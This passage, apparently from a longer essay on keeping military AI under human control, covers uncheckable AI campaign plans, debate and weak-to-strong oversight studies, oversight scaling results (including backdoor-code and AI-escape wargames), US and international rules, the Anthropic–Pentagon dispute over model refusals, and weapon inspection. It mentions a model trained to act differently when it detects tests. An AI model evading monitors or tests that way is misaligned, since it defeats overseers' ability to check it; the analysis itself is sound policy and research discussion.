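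Recent reports of weapons operating alone don't show that these systems know more than the people checking them. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, describes a claim that Ukrainian forces used ten drones that found and attacked targets after losing their communications link. It also describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia and apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. If these accounts are right, people are handing over targeting decisions, but an army may do that because the enemy is jamming its radios, even if the drone's judgment is worse than a soldier's.

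### A campaign plan that nobody can judge

Suppose officers must decide whether to approve a 30-day campaign recommended by their army's AI system, with 40 strikes and three troop movements. The system estimates that the army would have an 80% chance of reaching a key river with this plan, compared with 60% under the staff's plan. One early strike would destroy a railway bridge far from the front. The army would not attack the enemy's main headquarters, although it is within range, and would stop all attacks for four days in the second week. No staff officer can explain why this should work better than the staff's plan. But the system has planned 20 smaller operations, and all of them succeeded.

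| Part of the plan | What the staff can do |
|---|---|
| Whether each target is military | Check the intelligence on all 40, including its date |
| Expected civilian harm | Make a separate estimate, and compare the system's past estimates with what investigators found |
| Fuel, ammunition and travel times | Recalculate them |
| The military advantage of each strike | Judge it only if the strike is useful by itself |
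| Why the sequence works | Test a few early predictions |
| What it risks after day 30 | List the dangers they can think of |

The top half of the table covers much of what can go wrong. Staff who lack the time for these checks would have that problem even if the system knew no more than they did.

The row on military advantage raises a legal problem. Suppose that destroying the railway bridge would probably kill two civilians. If trains bring ammunition across it every night, the staff can weigh that advantage against the deaths. But if the bridge matters only because its loss will somehow affect an enemy decision twelve days later, they have no advantage they can weigh. Canada's wider definition of military advantage, which looks at the whole campaign, doesn't help, because they don't understand the campaign. The commander could argue that 20 successes make her expectation of an advantage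 reasonable, but that record is evidence about whole plans, not about how much this bridge contributes.

If nobody can state the advantage, she should probably take the bridge off the list. But that changes the plan. In the chess puzzle, a cautious player who left out the odd bishop move but kept the queen sacrifice would lose. The system could calculate a new plan without the bridge, but the staff would then have to start their checks again.

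The 20 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. By the calculation used earlier for error-free trials, they support 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%, and only for similar operations, whereas this one is larger. The record also depends on how success was defined. If it meant holding the objective on the last day, an operation that took a town and provoked a wider war three months later would count as a success. The staff would then be judging the system by a proxy, as the vault's owners did when they relied on the camera.

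Risks after day 30 are the hardest to check because the system may never have calculated them. Suppose two of the 40 targets are radars that the enemy also uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. Although they are military objectives and nobody lives nearby, destroying them could persuade the enemy's leaders that a nuclear attack was coming. An experienced officer might think of that, but she is much less likely to notice a danger that arises only from the combination of a destroyed bridge, a spared headquarters and a four-day pause.

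The staff can at least ask the system for predictions they can test along the way. If it predicts that the enemy will move its reserve brigade north by day 6 and the brigade stays put, the commander can halt the plan. This limits the damage from a bad plan if she can reverse the early steps. A correct prediction is only weak evidence that the plan is good, because day 6 is much easier to predict than day 30.

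### Can other machines help?

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. Most of these methods use AI systems to help check the work.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. The hope is that a judge who would never find a flaw by herself can recognise it once an opponent points it out. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. An officer who questions the planning system is in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which consultants had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and judges did worse with them than with a debate. With human consultants, many of the errors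 arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The paper also notes that a system's answers can steer which questions the person asks next.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. With weighted voting by a group of judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

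Even with these gains, people were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for random guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that increase was not statistically significant. Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

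*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simpler version of debate, in which one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher than under consultancy, which has no critic, mostly because it approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

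This is a promising hypothesis, but it rests on only five pairings. A planning staff could easily adopt the method by having a second system look for an enemy response that defeats the plan, then examining that response. But an army couldn't test its critic the way Elasky and colleagues tested theirs. They could confirm that their critics were better than their judges because every problem had a known answer, and campaign plans don't have one.

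### How fast oversight weakens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens as the gap in ability grows. They set an overseer against a system trying to defeat it in four games, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings work as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is its rating and H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give it 50%, and an opponent 400 points better cuts that to 9%.

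They also considered chains in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. The table shows their estimates of how often this oversight succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
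| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The success rate falls further for stronger systems. Debate has the highest rate, but a judge who guessed between two sides would be right half the time, so that rate is less impressive than it looks.

A chain fails if any step fails, which limits how much it helps. Suppose the game favours overseers enough that directly overseeing a system 400 points more capable works 50% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps works 76% of the time, and both work 58% of the time. With three models in between, each step works 85% of the time, but all four work only 52% of the time.

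These games are simplifications, and the models that played them are now old. The hidden code only had to pass automated tests, and the wargames were role-play. In the code game, stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor but no better at hiding it. We can therefore infer little about a military system in 2026 from the exact percentages. It is more useful to know that overseers' odds depend heavily on the task, because this suggests choosing tasks in which they have the advantage.

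Weak-to-strong training is another approach. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people training a system that surpasses them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the surprising result that a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the performance gap after learning only from one at the level of GPT-2. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong one would score 90% with correct labels, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 75%.

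For this to work, the strong model has to learn the pattern behind the labels without learning the labeller's mistakes. A model that learned the mistakes too would be doing the same thing as the human simulator. Too many weak labels can make the gains collapse, according to large-scale experiments that the paper cites. Moving to new material also causes losses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained models to predict people's preferences in one domain and tested them in another. Learning from weak labels lowered accuracy by 1.15 percentage points for the basic method and 0.23 for the best one, beyond the loss that the change of domain would have caused with correct labels. Those losses are small, but measuring them also required correct labels for the new domain.

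Researchers also need known answers to measure how well AI auditors work, so they tested the auditing agent on planted behaviours. An army could use an auditor to look for signs that its planning system was concealing something. If the auditor found none, the staff would still not know whether the plan was good, because an honest system can be wrong.

### Is checking easier than planning?

People can often check things they could never have produced, which is the strongest reason for optimism. The switch puzzle from the proof about neural networks is one example. Similarly, a staff officer can confirm that a supply route avoids minefields without being able to find such a route.

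How well people can check a system depends on what it claims. "This route avoids the known minefields" covers only one route, while "No enemy response defeats this plan" covers every possible response. The staff can refute the second claim with one counterexample, but they can't confirm it by checking a few responses. Critics are therefore useful for rejecting plans but much less useful for approving them.

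An army could therefore restrict the system to outputs its staff can check. It might ask for supply routes, for flaws in the staff's own plan, or for targets with the supporting intelligence attached, and leave the choice of campaign to people. This seems the right default today, when there is no good evidence that machines plan campaigns better than people do. The army would give up whatever advantage the uncheckable plans really had. In the example, that advantage is supposedly 20 percentage points, though the figure comes from the system itself.

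Some people doubt that this advantage will ever be large, because military judgment lacks the feedback that made game-playing systems superhuman. AlphaZero could play millions of games, each with exact rules and a definite result. Armies fight few campaigns, cannot replay them with one decision changed, and argue for decades about why they ended as they did. A simulator can supply millions of campaigns, but what a system learns from them applies to real war only as far as the simulator is accurate. Simulators can be accurate enough for dogfights, which depend mostly on physics that engineers understand well. They are much less reliable for a campaign whose outcome depends on whether a government will surrender.

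This is a good argument against expecting superhuman campaign planners soon. But the same shortage of feedback makes it hard to show that a planner is mediocre. The staff in the example can't tell whether a plan is too clever for them or just odd. A system could gain a reputation for superior judgment from a run of easy victories, and officers who couldn't follow its reasoning might assume the reasoning was deep.

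### The pressure to defer

Restricting a system to outputs that people can check also requires restraint from competitors. Christiano and colleagues recognise that people could avoid building systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but worry that if such systems prove very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

Suppose two armies each use a system that produces a plan with a 10% chance of causing an escalation neither side wants. A day of checking would halve that chance. If both armies check, the chance that at least one plan causes an escalation is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. If both skip the check, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and neither gains time on the other. Each may still prefer to skip it, because an army that checks while its enemy doesn't loses a day. Automation bias also discourages checking, as does a superior who asks why the staff overruled a system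 that had succeeded 20 times.

Similar reasoning appears in national policy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that any lead gained this way is temporary, and notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

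His argument is about regulation and works less well for a commander, who may need her advantage only for a month. But how fast she needs to act varies greatly between decisions. A ship's crew has seconds to respond to a missile, and the enemy sets that limit. A 30-day campaign usually takes weeks to prepare, so a commander who has no time to check the plan should ask whether the enemy or her own side set the deadline.

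## Who checks military AI systems now, and what can they see?

The staff officers in the campaign example could question the planning system and check the intelligence it used. Most institutions meant to oversee such a system can see much less. The table shows roughly what each can usually inspect.

| Checker | Model weights | Test results | Records of use | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Its own | Only if the military shares them | Yes |
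| Armed force | If the contract provides for it | Its own, plus what the developer hands over | Yes, if anyone keeps them | Yes |
| Legislature | Rarely | On request, often as a summary | Through investigators, if the military cooperates | On request |
| Court | Only if a case turns on them | As evidence, unless secrecy prevents it | As evidence, unless secrecy prevents it | As evidence |
| Other states | No | Published ones | Mostly wreckage and intercepted signals | No |

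The developer and the military user are best placed to check a system, but each has only part of the evidence. If a ship recogniser has learned to rely on naval cranes, its developer could find the cranes in the training images, and the navy could notice that the model does worse away from port. Each might need the other's information to work out what went wrong.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and a legal review like the one in Article 36. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use.

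The directive also requires explainability, which is unusual. Designers must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But it doesn't say what counts as an explanation or who the relevant personnel are. An engineer who can describe how she trained a network might satisfy the clause without being able to say why the network labelled a particular van a target. The checklist for final approval covers test results, training and an interface that operators can understand, but not reasons for individual decisions, so in practice the directive relies mainly on testing.

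The directive also sets no failure rate. It tells officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and lets them decide what those levels are. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for newer AI.

Some systems don't have to go through the senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, which seems sensible. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find and rank those targets, so a weapon could be exempt even if its operator spends 20 seconds on each one and nearly always agrees with the software. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that aren't weapons, which probably leaves out much decision-support software. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that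 the directive also doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops.

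The memorandum says AI systems should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and requires testing, but it doesn't call for explanations. It also says that no company may be able to disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps verification by ruling out silent updates. But The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that it also prevents a company with safety concerns from withdrawing its model on its own.

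### Allied and international rules

The most relevant international documents set broader and mostly weaker standards than US policy does. NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Under one of them, explainability and traceability, AI applications should be appropriately understandable. In 2023 the United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed.

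The European Union's AI Act is binding and detailed, but Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same recognition model to a navy and a police force, the Act can apply to the police version but not to the naval one.

| Document | Explanation | Testing | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, to "relevant personnel" | Yes, in realistic conditions | Yes, and auditable |
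| NSPM-11 | No | Yes | Leaves reporting rules to later policy |
| NATO principles | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
| Political Declaration | No, but users must understand the system's limits | Yes, throughout its life | Yes, and auditable by defence staff |
| EU AI Act | Nothing for purely military systems | Nothing for purely military systems | Nothing for purely military systems |

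None of these documents gives an outsider the right to inspect a weapon. Where they call for audits, the auditors are the military's own staff.

### Does the Pentagon follow its own guidelines?

Congress can get some information about military AI projects through its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In October 2026, the GAO published a report based partly on a survey of officials building 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the 10 officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

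Some of these projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to give a reliable rate for all 300. The answers are also the officials' own accounts, which are weaker evidence than test data. But the monitoring answers are worrying, because a fault like the one with the tarpaulins may appear only after deployment. The Pentagon office that teaches staff about the guidelines had authority to hire 10 people in 2023 and had filled three of those positions by February 2026.

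The Pentagon is trying to approve some weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on weapons that shoot down drones. The order says lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials should reuse test results that another part of the government has already accepted. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Faster approval is easier to justify for these weapons than for most, since the targets are machines and soldiers can die if the weapons arrive late. Reusing test results is reasonable as long as the software and surroundings are the same, but a busy official may not realize that a network has been retrained since it was tested.

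A Senate bill would give a new command for autonomous systems its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command that wanted the weapons would then also judge whether they worked. The provision might not become law.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls this combination of problems a "double black box". The outer box is the secrecy that surrounds national security, and the inner one is an AI system that even its creators may not understand (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025, *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about her book). Deeks points out that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and among the least transparent to the public (Deeks, 2025, *The Double Black Box*).

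Government secrecy and the technical opacity of AI make each other harder to overcome. A legislator with a security clearance may learn that a targeting model was 98% accurate but not know to ask whether the test included towns. An academic who would know to ask that usually has no clearance. A judge may lack both the expertise and the evidence, because the US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold information whose disclosure would harm national security.

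NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and hasn't released, even though it is unclassified. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present, but the public can't read the document to check. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to specific weapons.

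In a 2023 Lawfare essay, *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks suggested, as one remedy, governing the riskiest uses of AI by rules similar to those for covert action. US law requires the president to approve each covert action personally and inform selected members of Congress. A narrower provision, which the Emerging Technology Observatory summarises, would require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days whenever it waived Directive 3000.09, and to give its reasons.

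These measures would open the outer box a little. A president who had to sign off on a weapon would have a reason to ask hard questions about it, and legislators would at least know that it existed. The measures would do less to open the inner box, because a notice can describe a system accurately without helping Congress judge it. A more useful notice would include the test conditions, the number of trials and the known failures, and the committee would need its own engineers with security clearances to interpret it.

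### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

Developers are a different kind of check because they can refuse to sell their systems. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over the limits of that power.

Anthropic let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the conservative site RedState's detailed account of the ruling. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The dispute grew after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports in the court record identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

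In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its removal from military systems and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts, and so far each side has won once.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against a parallel designation under a different statute, which defines a supply-chain risk by what an "adversary" might do. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation 2–1. The law in that case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this deliberately when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in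 ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this stretched the word "manipulate" too far. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the California ruling remained in effect.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both based their cases partly on the difficulty of predicting what an opaque model will do. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, according to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The Pentagon argued that commanders couldn't be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. According to the court record, Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. A written contract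 couldn't settle either worry, because the model might still refuse permitted tasks or perform forbidden ones.

### Who should decide what a model may do?

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument against letting AI suppliers add their own conditions on military use. Voters can remove a government and legislators can change the law, but nobody elected the managers of an AI company. If every supplier added its own conditions, an officer might have to remember which model would help with which lawful task. A limit that first appears during an operation could also get people killed.

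Anthropic's best argument is that it has the weights and the training data, so it may know about a weakness that the buyer has missed. Whether a use is lawful can also depend on how well the model works, as it did for the recogniser at sea and in the town, and the phrase "all lawful purposes" doesn't specify who has to notice the difference. A public limit set by an outsider has some value when the user makes that judgment alone and in secret.

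This argument supports Anthropic's limit on weapons better than its limit on surveillance. A developer has special knowledge of whether its model can tell a combatant from a civilian, but not of how much surveillance a democracy should accept. The surveillance limit therefore depends more on the company's values, and it would be better for Congress to set it by law. Even on weapons, the developer's knowledge is a reason for the military to listen and test, but it doesn't obviously entitle the company to make the final decision. Still, it is ordinary for a company to refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the government can look for another supplier.

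The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also encourage developers to train models that refuse too few unlawful requests. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them unlawful. With cautious training, it refuses 19 of the unlawful requests and 50 of the lawful ones. With more permissive training, it refuses 12 unlawful requests and 5 lawful ones. A buyer who counts only lawful requests refused will see a tenfold improvement, although the number of unlawful requests carried out has risen from 1 to 8. The ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to prefer the second model. But if a contractor can lose its business because its model refuses lawful requests, and nobody outside can measure how many unlawful ones it carries out, developers will have a strong reason to train for fewer refusals.

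### The treaty talks

Many states would rather limit autonomous weapons by treaty. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to have a group of government experts spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The parties did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty.

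About 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed treaty negotiations before the conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

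The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. Both reactions are reasonable. The experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), and they now have a mandate to turn those elements into a text. But a state that blocked a binding treaty this year can do so again in 2028.

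### Could states inspect each other's software?

A treaty would also need a way to catch cheating. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a missile, but software has nothing similar for them to count.

A small drone with a camera, a radio and an explosive charge could have two modes. In one, it sends a picture to its operator and waits for permission to attack. In the other, it attacks anything its recognition model scores above 0.9. The two modes may differ by a single line in a settings file, so an inspector who finds the drone in the first mode in the morning learns little about how it will operate that afternoon.

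A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could help inspectors a little. Changing even one weight in a network would almost certainly change its fingerprint. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of an approved model and compare it with that of the software on drones they picked at random. A match would show that the files were the same, but not that the approved model obeyed the law, and the owner could load a different model after the inspectors left. Armies that retrain their models every few weeks would also keep producing new fingerprints.

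Handing over a model for proper testing would be dangerous for the state that owns it, because an enemy who obtained a copy could search for patterns that cause it to make errors and paint them on military trucks. Few governments would accept that risk, even with allies. A neutral laboratory could run the tests in secret and publish only a pass or a fail, but the owner might have trained the model to behave differently when it detected test conditions.

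The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. These are sensible aims, but whether a weapon complies depends largely on its software and how people use it. Inspectors could more easily check a rule about hardware, such as a requirement that every armed drone carry a working radio link, though an army could ignore the link in battle. States could also agree to preserve their records and deposit digital fingerprints of them with a neutral body every day. Investigators who later obtained the records of a suspicious strike could then tell whether anyone had altered them since the deposit, but not whether they had been complete. A state might also refuse to hand them over.

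### Readiness levels, safety cases and outside evaluators

Some improvements don't require a treaty. Defence buyers already use technology readiness levels, a NASA scale that runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in real operations. They could add alignment criteria to the scale. For example, a weapon might have to pass the surrender test to reach level 6, and pass it on footage without the usual signs of a test to reach level 7. Because funding often depends on these levels, developers would have to take the criteria seriously. However, the scale assumes that a system keeps the level it has reached. A recogniser at level 9 in the closed sea might deserve a 4 in a town, or after retraining. Officials should assign the level to a particular version in a particular use, and be willing to lower it.

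A safety case requires more. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the ship recogniser, the top claim might be that it will attack no more than one civilian vessel in a year of use in the closed area. Supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would cover the error rate, the amount of civilian traffic and the crew's ability to stop an attack. A reviewer can then see which claim the argument depends on most, and challenge it. Safety cases suit opaque systems fairly well because they require an honest account of what the evidence supports, but not an explanation of the network.

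But a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his 2009 review the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found it full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Reviewers of military AI would be tempted to make the same assumption after a run of successful operations, and they would know less about how the AI could fail than engineers knew about how fuel pipes could fail.

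Someone independent therefore has to test the argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to doing so. These evaluators could examine weights, training data and failed tests that never appear in a system card. That would be a large improvement over testing a finished product from outside, but it would depend on who paid the evaluators, whether the company could end their access, and whether they could publish unfavorable findings.

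The evaluators would also be unable to see how the military used a model in secret. A model might enter service with different safeguards from those it had when it left the company, and be connected to targeting data the evaluators had never seen. To follow it, they would need security clearances, access to the version in service and its records of use, and the right to report to a legislature without the permission of the officials they were checking. A Pentagon rule for software development offers a small precedent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since September, that requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction also requires approved AI services to let designated authorities audit their use. If the military kept the same records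 for targeting systems, an investigator could at least establish which version of a model had contributed to a strike.
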